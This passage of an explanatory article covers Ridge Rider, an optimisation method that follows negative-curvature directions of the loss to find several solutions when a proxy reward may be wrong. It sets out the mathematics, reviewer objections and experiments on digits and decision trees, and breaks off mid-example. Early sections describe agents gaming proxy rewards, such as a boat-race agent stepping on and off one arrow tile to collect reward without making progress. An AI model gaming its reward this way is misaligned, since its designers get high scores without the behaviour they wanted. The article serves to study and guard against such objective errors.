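# Ridge Rider and related methods: searching in several directions at once when a reinforcement-learning objective may be wrong

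## Why one objective and one solution may not be enough

Ridge Rider is an optimisation algorithm for models with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks. An ordinary training run ends in one solution, whereas Ridge Rider follows several paths from one starting point to find several different solutions for the same training objective. Parker-Holder, Metz and colleagues (2020) proposed it for cases where the quantity a designer can train on is only a stand-in for what the designer wants. They first collect a varied set of solutions, then choose among them using information that was not used in training. Other researchers also try to guard against a wrong objective but use quite different methods, such as training on many possible rewards at once.

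Much of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy, here a function with parameters $\theta$. Training looks for the parameters with the highest expected return,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t r_t,$$

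where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Flipping the sign turns the return into a loss $\mathcal{L} = -J$, which training tries to make small. The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step downhill:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t),$$

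with $\alpha$ the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the workhorse of the field, does the same with a gradient estimated from a random sample of data.

### A reward that stands in for the goal

The real goal is often impractical to measure during training. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* gives the example of training a language model to give helpful and accurate answers. People have to check such answers carefully, so OpenAI trains a second model to predict their preferences and uses its predictions as an objective that is easier to compute. This kind of substitute is called a proxy reward. The true reward is the number that would express what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can compute it.

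In the boat race, a small test environment, an agent moves around a looped track and earns a proxy reward of +3 each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise. The designer wants the agent to complete laps, so the true return measures net clockwise progress. An agent can keep collecting the proxy reward without making net progress by repeatedly stepping on and off a single arrow tile.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, used this environment to test how close the good and bad policies are. They trained ten agents on the true return, and all ten learned to follow the track. They then changed each agent's parameters to make its behaviour as different as possible while preserving the proxy return. Three of the ten searches, those that changed behaviour most, ended with an agent oscillating over one arrow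 with zero net progress.

That pair of policies is roughly tied under the proxy, but a proxy can also rank the worse policy higher. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates a definition from Skalse and colleagues, who call a proxy hackable if, for some pair of policies, it ranks strictly higher the one that is strictly worse under the true reward. The same paper points out that hackability alone doesn't determine whether the policy that training produces will be any good. A method that collects several high-scoring policies can still include a good one when the proxy scores are tied, but a search that keeps only top scorers will discard the good policy if the proxy places the bad one far ahead.

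Parker-Holder and colleagues describe the problem using the popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's original formulation, which Manheim and Garrabrant recall in a footnote to *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (2018), was the narrower claim that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an example from a training log. Its proxy rewarded surface features of a legal-reasoning model's output. Over about 15,000 reward evaluations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03, so the later optimisation achieved essentially nothing the designer wanted.

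Supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, has the same problem. *Goodhart’s law, diversity and a series of seemingly unrelated toy problems*, a plain-language account by Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2020), describes a network that recognises sheep by the green background and fails completely on a picture of sheep on a beach. The idea comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), which reports slightly different cases. There, classifiers miss cows on a beach, and one may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

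Geirhos and colleagues also isolated the cause in a toy example, where they trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: classify by shape, by number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. The network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the objects. Nothing in the training data favours shape, although people expect the network to use it.

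*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports the same pattern in medical imaging, language processing and clinical risk prediction, where one training pipeline can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in use. An alternative solution is not necessarily worse. In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues started from simulated flies that had learned to track an odour plume by surging upwind. Their search found a policy that moves along the edge of the plume instead. Its training return was comparable, so return alone gave no reason to prefer it, but it outperformed the original when the odour was sparse or the wind changed direction.

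### Slopes, curvature and saddle points

Parker-Holder and colleagues argue that repeating the training from different random starting points, the obvious way to get several solutions, typically produces the same type of solution each time. The shape of the loss partly explains this.

We can think of the loss as the height of a landscape, with the parameters as map coordinates. A local optimum, which for a loss is a local minimum, is the bottom of a hollow, where the ground is level and rises on every side. A saddle point is like a mountain pass, where the ground is also level but rises towards the peaks on either side and falls towards the valleys in front and behind. The gradient is zero at both points, so we can't tell them apart from the gradient alone.

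Second derivatives can. The Hessian $\mathcal{H}$ is the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvectors are the directions $e_i$ that it only stretches:

$$\mathcal{H}e_i = \lambda_i e_i.$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the loss along that direction. The loss curves upward if $\lambda_i$ is positive and downward if it is negative, and it bends more sharply when the absolute value of $\lambda_i$ is larger. At a local minimum, no eigenvalue is negative. In Ridge Rider, a "ridge" is an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue.

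Take a loss with three parameters which near the origin looks like

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(-4x^2 - y^2 + z^2\right).$$

The origin is a saddle point, the eigenvectors are the three axes, and the eigenvalues are −4, −1 and 1. If gradient descent starts a tiny distance away, displaced equally along all three axes, with step size 0.1, each step multiplies $x$ by 1.4, $y$ by 1.1 and $z$ by 0.9. After twenty steps $x$ has grown more than 800-fold and $y$ less than sevenfold, so the path runs almost exactly along the $x$ axis. Another random start will usually change little besides the sign of $x$. In an appendix, Parker-Holder and colleagues derive the general rule, as a well-known fact, that each step multiplies the displacement along $e_i$ by $1-\alpha\lambda_i$ while the parameters stay close to the saddle. The displacement along the direction of steepest downward curvature therefore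 outgrows the others exponentially fast.

The steepest way down does not necessarily lead to the best solution. In a two-dimensional illustration by the same researchers, gradient descent from near the centre reaches only two local minima, both along the steep direction, while the lowest points of the surface lie along the gentler one. Ridge Rider sends separate copies of the model along different eigenvectors, including the gentle ones.

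Curvature is hard to compute in full because the Hessian of a model with a million parameters has a trillion entries. Practical methods never form the full matrix. They compute Hessian-vector products, the Hessian multiplied by one chosen vector $v$, using the identity $\mathcal{H}v = \nabla\big((\nabla\mathcal{L})\cdot v\big)$, which standard software evaluates directly. For example, *Curvature-Equilibrated Policy Optimization for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures curvature only within the small subspace that recent gradients span, using one Hessian-vector product per basis vector.

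Some measurements from reinforcement learning are consistent with gradients being confined to a few directions. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) estimated the Hessian on simulated control tasks and found that curvature was far larger in a few directions than in the rest. A considerable fraction of the gradient lay within the 100 sharpest directions. But the paper ranked directions by largest eigenvalue, so its results are only indirect evidence about the downward-curving directions that matter at a saddle.

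### Producing first, choosing afterwards

Ridge Rider addresses Goodhart's law in two steps. It first searches for a finite set of solutions using only the training objective. The designer then picks one using a selection signal, which is information not used in training. In supervised learning, this signal can come from a held-out validation set. In reinforcement learning, it might come from a trial under changed conditions or from a person watching the agent for a few minutes.

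A designer who has such a signal cannot always train on it. Sometimes collecting it during training would take too much work, since a person can inspect twenty finished policies but not every step of a training run. Parker-Holder and colleagues also name two goals that by definition cannot be optimised directly, generalisation to unseen data and cooperation with an unknown partner, because the data or partner would then no longer be new. Even where training on the signal is possible, it tends to make the signal less reliable. For example, a validation score is no longer a fair estimate of future performance once somebody optimises it.

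Picking one item from a short list also optimises the score, but so weakly that its effect can be bounded. Parker-Holder and colleagues point to the known error bounds for finite sets of candidates. In the simplest of these, the designer tests $k$ finished candidates on $n$ independent cases, each scored between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate's measured average then lies within

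$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its real average. For 1,000 cases and $\delta = 0.05$ the margin is about 0.058 with 20 candidates and 0.075 with 2,000. A hundred times more choice costs less than two points of accuracy. Gradient training on the same 1,000 cases has no comparable guarantee from this argument, because the parameter settings it might reach are in effect unlimited.

The bound assumes that the test cases come from the conditions the designer cares about, and that the candidates were fixed before anyone looked at the results. Parker-Holder and colleagues also suggest using validation performance to guide the search, to avoid computing every solution. That is sensible, but $k$ must then count every solution the search could have reached.

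Searching for several solutions protects against a wrong objective only if the set contains a good solution and the selection signal identifies it. No bound can guarantee either condition.

A hundred near-copies of one policy are little more useful than one copy, so the search has to find policies that differ in ways that matter. In their boat-race experiment, Huang and colleagues started with good policies and found bad ones nearby. This shows that good and bad policies with matched proxy return can be close together. But a designer who needs help starts with a bad policy, such as an agent that circles one arrow, and the experiment did not test whether the same search would lead from there back to the track.

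A designer who has a good solution may still fail to recognise it. In the stars and moons example, Geirhos and colleagues note that test images of the same kind as the training images cannot separate the three rules. Randomising the size of the objects would expose the rule that counts pixels, but separating position from shape would also require moving the objects. The designer therefore needs some idea of how the candidates might differ in order to design a useful test. In the boat race, a glance at the agent is enough, but few real tasks are that easy to judge.

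The two conditions also compete for resources, because a larger set is more likely to contain a good solution but takes more testing. When a person has to evaluate each candidate, the extra time soon outweighs the improved chance of including a good one.

### What "several goals" can mean

Discussions of these methods often speak of agents with several goals, and the phrase covers three situations with different mathematics.

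Ridge Rider's setting has a single scalar loss with many solutions. The "goals" are the different things a low-loss solution may be doing, such as detecting sheep or detecting grass.

*Lyapunov Exponents for Diversity in Differentiable Games* (Lorraine, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) extends Ridge Rider to games, where each agent has its own loss that also depends on the other agents' parameters. The matrix that replaces the Hessian in a game need not be symmetric, so its eigenvalues can be complex, and Ridge Rider's method of following a downward-curving direction no longer applies directly. Generalized Ridge Rider instead looks for bifurcations, places where a small change in starting point leads training to a different outcome. The paper also lists a metric for ranking the solutions, which is the selection signal, as a separate component of any such search.

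Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives one agent several rewards, such as speed and energy use. The return becomes a vector $J$ with one entry per reward, and in general no single policy is best on every entry, as *AMOR* (2025) notes in its work on animated characters. A common approach, which *MOCHA* (2026) follows, is to choose weights $w$ and maximise the weighted sum $w^{\top}J$. A rule like this, which turns several rewards into one number, is called a scalarisation.

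Once the weights are fixed, the weighted sum is an ordinary single loss, so Ridge Rider could in principle start from a saddle point of that loss. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published paper that does this or otherwise runs Ridge Rider on one agent with several rewards. Of the two closest papers, *Aligned Multi Objective Optimization* (2025) uses curvature to decide how much weight each of several losses should get, and *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) uses the Hessian to bound how far performance will drop on new data. Neither follows eigenvectors towards different solutions, so the evidence on agents with several rewards has to come from other methods.

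## How Ridge Rider works

### Why gradient descent keeps taking the steepest way down

Close to a saddle point $\theta_0$, gradient descent comes to move mainly along the direction that curves downward most steeply, because each step multiplies the displacement along $e_i$ by $1-\alpha\lambda_i$. Parker-Holder and colleagues derive this factor by noting that the gradient there is almost linear in the displacement, $\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\approx\mathcal{H}(\theta-\theta_0)$. If two directions curve downward, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1<\lambda_2<0$, the displacement along the steeper one grows relative to the other by a factor of $(1-\alpha\lambda_1)/(1-\alpha\lambda_2)$ at every step.

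The power method is a textbook way to find the dominant eigenvector of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix. Gradient descent near a saddle in effect does this with the matrix $I-\alpha\mathcal{H}$, which is why random restarts around the saddle gain little.

Networks that begin with very small weights start near a saddle. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) describes one at the origin, where every weight is zero. Gradient descent stalls there until it finds an escape direction, and then the loss drops suddenly. If the network is still too simple to fit the data, training approaches another saddle at a lower loss and has to escape again.

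The bias towards one direction also depends on the optimiser. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that rescales each update to be equally strong in all the directions it contains. In their theoretical analysis of simple linear networks, gradient descent learns the components of the data one at a time, strongest first, and escapes a saddle before each, whereas a simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed and avoids the saddles. They then trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, adding to each image a bright pixel whose position also indicated the label. The network trained with SGD relied on the digit alone for much longer, while the one trained with Muon ended up relying more on the pixel. When the pixel was bright enough, the ranking reversed, and the Muon-trained network was better at recognising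 digits without the pixel.

The strongest feature can be the one a designer wants. In another test, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small linear network on 14 of the 49 possible pairings between seven input sources and seven output sources. SGD and the simplified Muon both fitted those 14 perfectly, but only SGD found the shared structure and got the unseen pairings right. Ridge Rider allows for this by keeping the steepest direction as one candidate among several. Muon changes how features mix during training but still returns a single solution.

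### The search, step by step

Ridge Rider's starting point is the maximally invariant saddle. A symmetry $\phi$ is a remapping of the parameters that never changes the loss, such as swapping everything the model has learned about two interchangeable options. Among the points that all symmetries leave in place, Parker-Holder and colleagues choose the one with the smallest gradient:

$$\theta^{\mathrm{MIS}}=\arg\min_\theta|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)|\quad\text{such that}\quad\phi(\theta)=\theta\ \text{ for every symmetry }\phi.$$

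A start that already favoured one of two interchangeable options would have made an arbitrary choice before the search began. In supervised learning, they approximate this point by giving the network very small random weights. For a tabular policy, which stores separate numbers for each action in each state, Lorraine and colleagues note that one can sometimes derive the saddle by hand. Otherwise a numerical search minimises

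$$|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)|-c\,H(\pi_\theta),\qquad c>0,$$

where $H(\pi_\theta)$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices.

The entropy term is needed because a policy can have a small gradient and still be a poor starting point. Consider a single choice where the policy picks option $i$ with probability $p_i$ and receives reward $r_i$. With the usual softmax parameters, the gradient for option $i$ is $p_i(r_i-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward. A policy that always picks the same option therefore has a gradient of zero, even if that option is bad. Rewarding entropy steers the search away from such policies, but it may also leave a nonzero gradient, because a policy that chooses evenly between unequal rewards is not exactly at a stationary point. In practice, Ridge Rider therefore starts at or near a saddle.

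Four functions then control the search. `GetRidges` finds the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues and orders them by curvature. From an exact saddle, the loss falls in both directions along each eigenvector, so each one can start two branches. The designer may keep only the eigenvectors with the $N$ most negative eigenvalues. Ridge Rider stores each branch in an archive with its parameters, eigenvector and eigenvalue.

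Once the search has picked a branch, it moves the parameters along the ridge,

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\alpha e_i,$$

where $e_i$ has length 1. Every step therefore has length $\alpha$. Gradient descent takes tiny steps near a saddle because the gradient is tiny there, but Ridge Rider leaves at full speed in whichever direction the branch prescribes.

The Hessian at the new point is slightly different, so `UpdateRidge` has to find the same ridge again. In the exact version, it recomputes all the eigenvectors and takes the one with the largest inner product with the previous direction. Since $-e_i$ is as valid an eigenvector as $e_i$, the implementation also has to choose the sign that continues forward. This tracking works because eigenvectors change continuously with the parameters as long as their eigenvalues stay distinct.

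`EndRide` is a heuristic that determines when a ride stops. It can test whether the curvature is still negative, whether the loss is still falling, or whether the ridge has turned too sharply in one step. When a ride ends, `GetRidges` runs again at the new point and adds any new branches to the archive. A path finishes when it reaches a region with no negative curvature, from which ordinary gradient descent can continue to a local minimum. If gradient descent reached another saddle instead, the search could restart there, though Parker-Holder and colleagues did not find this necessary in their experiments.

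The fingerprint $\Psi$ records which eigenvector the search took at each branching point. For example, $[2,1]$ means that the search followed the second ridge from the start and the first ridge at the next branching point. When several eigenvalues are equal, their order is arbitrary and the fingerprint no longer identifies a single path, which matters a great deal in the lever game. The fingerprint also leaves out the eigenvector's sign, so the two opposite directions along a ridge have the same fingerprint.

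`ChooseFromArchive` sets the order of the search. A first-in, first-out queue makes the search breadth-first, so it extends every early branch before going deeper into any of them, while a last-in, first-out queue makes it depth-first, so it follows one path to the end before backing up. Either way, the number of branches grows exponentially unless the designer limits it. If each branching follows ten ridges in both directions, there are 20 branches after the first branching and 8,000 after the third. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that symmetries produce repeated eigenvalues, so one branch can represent a whole group. In a problem with few symmetries, the designer still has to discard ridges without knowing where they lead.

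Parker-Holder and colleagues describe an earlier method, Eigen Vector Descent, that also moved a network's parameters along eigenvectors of the Hessian. At each step it tried every eigenvector, took the best and kept a single model. Ridge Rider instead stays with one ridge even when another looks better, and it keeps a set of candidates.

### A worked example with two parameters

The following loss is an illustration and does not come from the paper:

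$$\mathcal{L}(x,y)=-2x^2-\tfrac12y^2+x^4+\tfrac1{64}y^4+x^2y^2.$$

Replacing $x$ by $-x$, or $y$ by $-y$, does not change the loss. The origin is the only point that both sign changes leave in place, and the gradient there is zero, so it is the maximally invariant starting point. The Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues −4 along the $x$ axis and −1 along the $y$ axis.

Suppose gradient descent starts at (0.01, 0.01) with a step size of 0.1. At first, each step multiplies $x$ by 1.4 and $y$ by 1.1. At that rate, $x$ is about 0.57 and $y$ about 0.03 after twelve steps. The run then settles at (1, 0), where the loss is −1. A run that starts with negative $x$ ends at (−1, 0). The loss has two much better minima at (0, 4) and (0, −4), where it is −4, but gradient descent starting from $y=\pm0.01$ reaches one of them only if $x$ starts within roughly a ten-millionth of zero.

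Ridge Rider now runs with the same step size, and `EndRide` stops each ride when the loss stops falling. The first ridge leads along the $x$ axis and reaches (1, 0) after ten steps. Both eigenvalues are positive there (8 and 1), so that path is finished. The second ridge leads along the $y$ axis and reaches (0, 4) after forty steps, where the eigenvalues are 28 and 2. When the search also follows the opposite directions, it finds all four minima, grouped under two fingerprints, [1] and [2].

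The curvatures along the second ridge change a good deal on the way:

| Position on the ridge | Curvature along $x$ | Curvature along $y$ | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $y=0$ | −4.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| $y=1.2$ | −1.12 | −0.73 | −0.69 |
| $y=1.3$ | −0.62 | −0.68 | −0.80 |
| $y=2.4$ | 7.52 | 0.08 | −2.36 |
| $y=4$ | 28.00 | 2.00 | −4.00 |

At the start, the $y$ direction has the second most negative curvature. The two eigenvalues cross near $y=1.29$, and after that the $y$ direction has the most negative curvature. A program that always followed the second eigenvector would turn at a right angle at $y=1.3$ and move along $x$. Choosing the eigenvector by overlap keeps the program on the ridge.

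Tracking is harder if the path is slightly off course. At $x=0.01$ instead of 0, the best-matching eigenvector rotates by about 36 degrees between $y=1.2$ and $y=1.3$, which lowers the overlap to 0.81. Parker-Holder and colleagues used a break threshold of 0.95 in their decision trees, and a search with that threshold would stop there and branch again.

The stopping rule also affects the search tree. If `EndRide` had stopped a ride as soon as the curvature turned positive, the ride along the first ridge would have ended at $x=0.6$. The loss still curves downward along $y$ there, so the search would have opened another branch.

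The order of the search also needs care. Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest that one could rank the archive by the loss achieved so far. In this example, after ten steps the first ridge has reached a loss of −1 and the second only −0.48. With this ranking, a search with a small budget would abandon the second ridge, which leads to the deeper minimum, for much the same reason that gradient descent never finds that minimum.

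### Following ridges in a large network

Recomputing every eigenvector after each step is practical with two parameters or a small table, but not with a network that recognizes handwritten digits, which has about 100,000 parameters even with a single hidden layer of 128 units. The approximate version of Ridge Rider replaces the two slow operations with ones that need only Hessian-vector products.

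In `GetRidges`, Ridge Rider estimates the $N$ most negative eigenvalues of the Hessian and their eigenvectors, using either the power method or the related but faster Lanczos method. Both methods build their estimates by multiplying vectors by the Hessian, and both work best at the extremes of the spectrum. Parker-Holder and colleagues therefore list the middle of the spectrum, where many of the gentler ridges lie, as an open problem.

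In `UpdateRidge` it treats the search for the new eigenvector as a small optimisation problem of its own. After each move of the parameters, gradient descent adjusts $e_i$ and $\lambda_i$ to minimise

$$L(e_i,\lambda_i;\theta)=\left\|\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\mathcal{H}(\theta)\frac{e_i}{\|e_i\|}-\frac{e_i}{\|e_i\|}\right\|^2.$$

This loss is zero exactly when $\mathcal{H}e_i=\lambda_ie_i$. It is therefore zero for every eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, and nothing in the formula favours the ridge that the search was following. The starting guess has to supply that information. The algorithm starts from the previous eigenvector $e_i'$ and corrects the previous eigenvalue $\lambda_i'$ to first order:

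$$\lambda_i(\theta)\approx\lambda_i'+e_i'^{\top}\big(\mathcal{H}(\theta)-\mathcal{H}(\theta')\big)e_i',$$

where $\theta'$ are the parameters before the move. If the parameters move only a little, the nearest solution should be the same ridge.

The version of Ridge Rider used in the digit experiments is simpler than the full tree search. It draws a random whole number $r$ between 1 and a chosen maximum, finds the $r$-th most negative eigenvalue on a random batch of data, and follows the corresponding ridge. When the ride ends, it draws a new $r$. The archive holds at most one entry, so each run returns one network, and getting a varied set requires repeating the run with different draws.

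Starting near zero causes a problem in deeper networks that the paper doesn't discuss. With two layers of weights, the output near the origin behaves like a product of two small numbers, and the loss has ordinary curvature there. With three or more layers, the output behaves like a product of three or more small numbers, so ignoring the constant offsets added in each layer, all the second derivatives that could make the loss curve downward are zero at the origin. Small non-zero starting weights restore some curvature, but the eigenvectors then depend partly on the random weights drawn.

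### What the two theorems guarantee

Both theorems in the paper depend on the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues run from largest to smallest, the gaps around the ridge are $\Delta_{i-1}=\lambda_{i-1}-\lambda_i$ and $\Delta_i=\lambda_i-\lambda_{i+1}$. Write $\Delta$ for the smaller of the two. Both also need a bound $\beta$ on how fast the Hessian can change from one point to another. (The main text glosses $\beta$ as a bound on the size of the Hessian, but the definition in the appendix and the proofs use its rate of change.)

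Theorem 1 concerns the loss along a ridge. It assumes that the gradient points sufficiently along the eigenvector,

$$\langle\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta),e_i(\theta)\rangle\ge\gamma\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\|\quad\text{for some }\gamma\in(0,1),$$

and that the step size is small enough, $\alpha\le\Delta\gamma^2/(16\beta)$. Two steps of exact Ridge Rider, from $\theta$ to $\theta''$, then reduce the loss by at least a fixed fraction of the gradient's size:

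$$\mathcal{L}(\theta'')\le\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\gamma\alpha\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\|.$$

The proof uses a Taylor expansion to track the loss over the two steps. The second step could increase the loss if the eigenvector turns too much during the first. A large gap limits how fast the eigenvector can turn, and a small step limits how far it turns. The last line of the proof also needs the curvature along the ridge to be negative enough to outweigh the third-order error terms, but the theorem does not list this assumption.

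At an exact saddle the gradient is zero, so the inequality only gives that the loss does not rise. Parker-Holder and colleagues cover the departure from the saddle with a separate, informal argument. For steps of $-\alpha e_i$, the gradient after $T$ steps is approximately

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_T)\approx-\alpha\sum_{t<T}\lambda_i(\theta_t)\,e_i(\theta_t).$$

If every eigenvalue in this sum is negative and every earlier direction has a positive overlap with the current one, another step along the ridge goes downhill. In their plain-language account, Pacchiano and colleagues simplify the condition to a positive overlap between the new ridge and the old one, which is too weak to guarantee this. If a ridge turns 10 degrees in the same direction at each step, consecutive directions have an overlap of 0.98, but after ten steps the ridge has turned 100 degrees and its overlap with the first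 direction is negative.

In the two-parameter example, the gradient along the second ridge always lies along the $y$ axis, so the first assumption holds with $\gamma$ arbitrarily close to 1. But the gap falls from 3 at the origin to zero at $y=1.29$, and the permitted step size falls to zero with it. The loss keeps falling at the crossing even though the theorem gives no guarantee there, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient for descent but not necessary.

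Theorem 2 concerns the approximate update. Let $g=\min(1/4,\Delta)$. If the parameters have moved from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ by no more than $g/\beta$, and the inner optimisation uses step size $g$, then after $t$ inner steps the estimate $e_t$ satisfies

$$|\langle e_t,e_i(\theta')\rangle|\ge1-\left(1-\frac g4\right)^t.$$

The estimate is exact when the overlap is 1, so the error shrinks exponentially at a rate set by the gap. The theorem guarantees an overlap of 0.99 after 72 inner steps with the best gap it allows, $g=1/4$, and after about 1,840 with a gap of 0.01. The proof also assumes that the search starts from the true eigenvector at the previous point and uses the exact Hessian. The digit experiments used a Hessian estimated from batches of data, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them.

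The eigenvectors at a branching point are orthogonal, but each copy of the model then follows its own ridge through its own region of the landscape. Neither theorem compares two ridges, so the theory does not guarantee that the copies stay apart.

### What the reviewers objected to

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published Parker-Holder and colleagues' paper, released its reviews. One reviewer tested ridges on random cubic functions of two variables and found that they sometimes diverged and sometimes converged, but could not prove a theorem either way. The meta-reviewer, who summed up the discussion, praised the method's novelty but regretted the lack of any mathematical insight into diversity, which they called a key claim of the paper. They also noted that the paper had no strong advocate.

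Removing the last term, $x^2y^2$, from the loss in the earlier illustration shows how ridges can converge. The first ridge still leads to (1, 0) and the second to (0, 4), but now both points are saddles. From (1, 0) the loss curves downward along $y$, and the next ride leads to (1, 4) or (1, −4). From (0, 4) it curves downward along $x$, and the next ride leads to (1, 4) or (−1, 4). Once the search has also followed all the opposite directions, the fingerprints [1, 1] and [2, 1] cover the same four minima, each with a loss of −5. Ridge Rider has then reached each minimum twice, and a few random restarts of ordinary gradient descent would have found them all. Different fingerprints only show that the routes differed, so checking whether the solutions differ requires comparing the finished models.

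In their published reply to the NeurIPS reviews, Parker-Holder and colleagues offered no theorem on diversity. They wrote that they could not guarantee finding all solutions in all settings, and suspected that someone could prove such a guarantee impossible. They seem right about that, but the paper also doesn't give conditions under which two ridges must end in different places, a weaker result that would have answered much of the objection.

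Another reviewer objected that the paper describes the method as starting from a saddle, but its first illustration starts from a maximum. In the reply, "saddle" means any stationary point with at least one direction of negative curvature, which includes maxima. This definition suits the method because the search only uses directions of negative curvature. The origin in the example above is also a maximum.

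The same reviewer proposed the simpler method of removing the steepest few eigenvectors from the gradient and descending along what remains, instead of finding and following the gentler eigenvectors. This should take less computation and be more numerically stable, because the steepest eigenvectors are the easiest to estimate. The reply does not take up the idea.

The objection about computation was more serious. Computing the full spectrum for $m$ parameters takes on the order of $m^3$ operations, and exact Ridge Rider does this at every step, for up to $m$ copies. The reply was that the approximate version needs only on the order of $m$ operations for a Hessian-vector product, and on the order of $mN$ for a solution that takes $N$ updates. Depth-first search also keeps memory use on the order of $m$.

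This avoids the cubic growth in computation, but each move of the parameters still takes a lot of work. The best digit run used 236 inner steps to re-estimate the eigenvector after each move. Each inner step needs two Hessian-vector products, one to evaluate the loss and one for its gradient, so a single move takes at least 472 products. In reinforcement learning, the agent also has to estimate the Hessian from noisy samples of its own behaviour. Pacchiano and colleagues concede in their account that it is fair to say the method needs a great many samples.

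A reviewer also doubted that Theorem 1's main assumption holds in practice, since millions of eigenvectors would all have to stay correlated with the gradient. But the theorem requires the correlation only between each copy of the model's own ridge and the gradient at that copy's position. Just after a copy leaves a saddle, the gradient lies almost entirely along its ridge. It is harder to say how long this correlation lasts as the ridge turns. Parker-Holder and colleagues replied that one can measure $\gamma$ at any point and set the step size accordingly, which would at least show when the guarantee no longer holds.

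The reviewer who had tested the cubic functions also asked for a comparison with random directions, with the sign flipped whenever they point uphill. If the variety of solutions comes simply from sending several copies in different downhill directions, random directions would work as well and require far less computation. Parker-Holder and colleagues ran this comparison on decision trees and handwritten digits.

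### Handwritten digits

Parker-Holder and colleagues used approximate Ridge Rider to train a small network with 128-unit hidden layers on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9. The parameters therefore moved only along estimated eigenvectors. The network reached about 98% accuracy on both training and test images. Ordinary training does at least as well, so the result mainly shows that the approximate version can train a network of this size.

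They then removed parts of the method, with a search over hyperparameters (settings such as step sizes) for each variant:

| Variant | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Approximate Ridge Rider | about 98% |
| Eigenvector never updated during a ride | no better than about 90% |
| Random directions, with or without a check for the downhill sign | at most 30% |

For the variant without updates, the reply to the reviewers gives a best value of about 92% rather than 90%. Both figures are close to what a linear classifier achieves, and a linear classifier can only add up weighted pixel values. The comparison was reasonably thorough, covering 2,000 random combinations of hyperparameters, and it supports the claim that re-estimating the ridge is worth the considerable extra computation on a network of this size. On the much smaller decision trees, fixed eigenvectors did nearly as well as updated ones.

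The reviewer had asked whether random directions would produce equally varied solutions. Their failure on the digit test doesn't settle this, because the test measured how accurate the networks became. In a space of 100,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 0.003 with any given useful one, so a network moving along it learns almost nothing. The test doesn't show what would happen if each run started in a random direction and then finished with gradient descent. The decision trees are a better test of variety because they have several distinct, countable solutions.

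On MNIST, the ridge that the network followed first affected which digits it learned first. Parker-Holder and colleagues varied only that ridge, keeping the initial weights and hyperparameters the same, and recorded the network's accuracy on each digit. When the network followed the ridges with the most negative curvature, it first learned to recognise 0 and 1. The middle ridges led it to learn 2 and 3 first, and ridges ranked beyond about 30 led it to learn features of the 8 first. These runs used different settings from the 98% run, including one inner step per move instead of 236.

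So different ridges do correspond to different features of the data, at least early in training. Pacchiano and colleagues take this as a sign that the curvature of the loss may reflect what is causal in a problem. MNIST can provide little evidence for that, because a good classifier must eventually recognise all ten digits, whichever it learned first, and networks that started on different ridges may well end up nearly identical.

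## Finding several rewarded policies in decision trees

Researchers can count the solutions in a decision tree with several rewarded endings and measure what share a search finds. Parker-Holder and colleagues used such trees to test Ridge Rider in reinforcement learning. The agent starts at the top and chooses left or right at each decision until it reaches an ending, where it receives a reward of either −1 or 10. Their example tree has six decisions and seven endings, three of which give a reward of 10.

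The policy is tabular, with one adjustable number per decision in that example. Because the researchers know the whole tree, they can calculate the expected return exactly by multiplying each ending's reward by the probability of reaching it and adding the results. Any policy that always reaches a rewarded ending earns the maximum of 10, so the training objective does not favor one rewarded ending over another. A search is scored by the percentage of rewarded endings it finds.

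### A tree small enough to work by hand

The following tree is an illustration and does not come from the paper. At the first decision, going left pays 10 at once. Going right leads to a second decision, where one option pays 10 and the other −1. Let $p$ be the probability of going left and $q$ the probability of choosing the 10 at the second decision. The agent misses the reward only if it goes right and then chooses badly, so

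$$J=10-11(1-p)(1-q),\qquad p=\frac1{1+e^{-x}},\quad q=\frac1{1+e^{-y}},$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two parameters. At $x=y=0$ the agent flips a fair coin at each decision and earns 7.25 on average.

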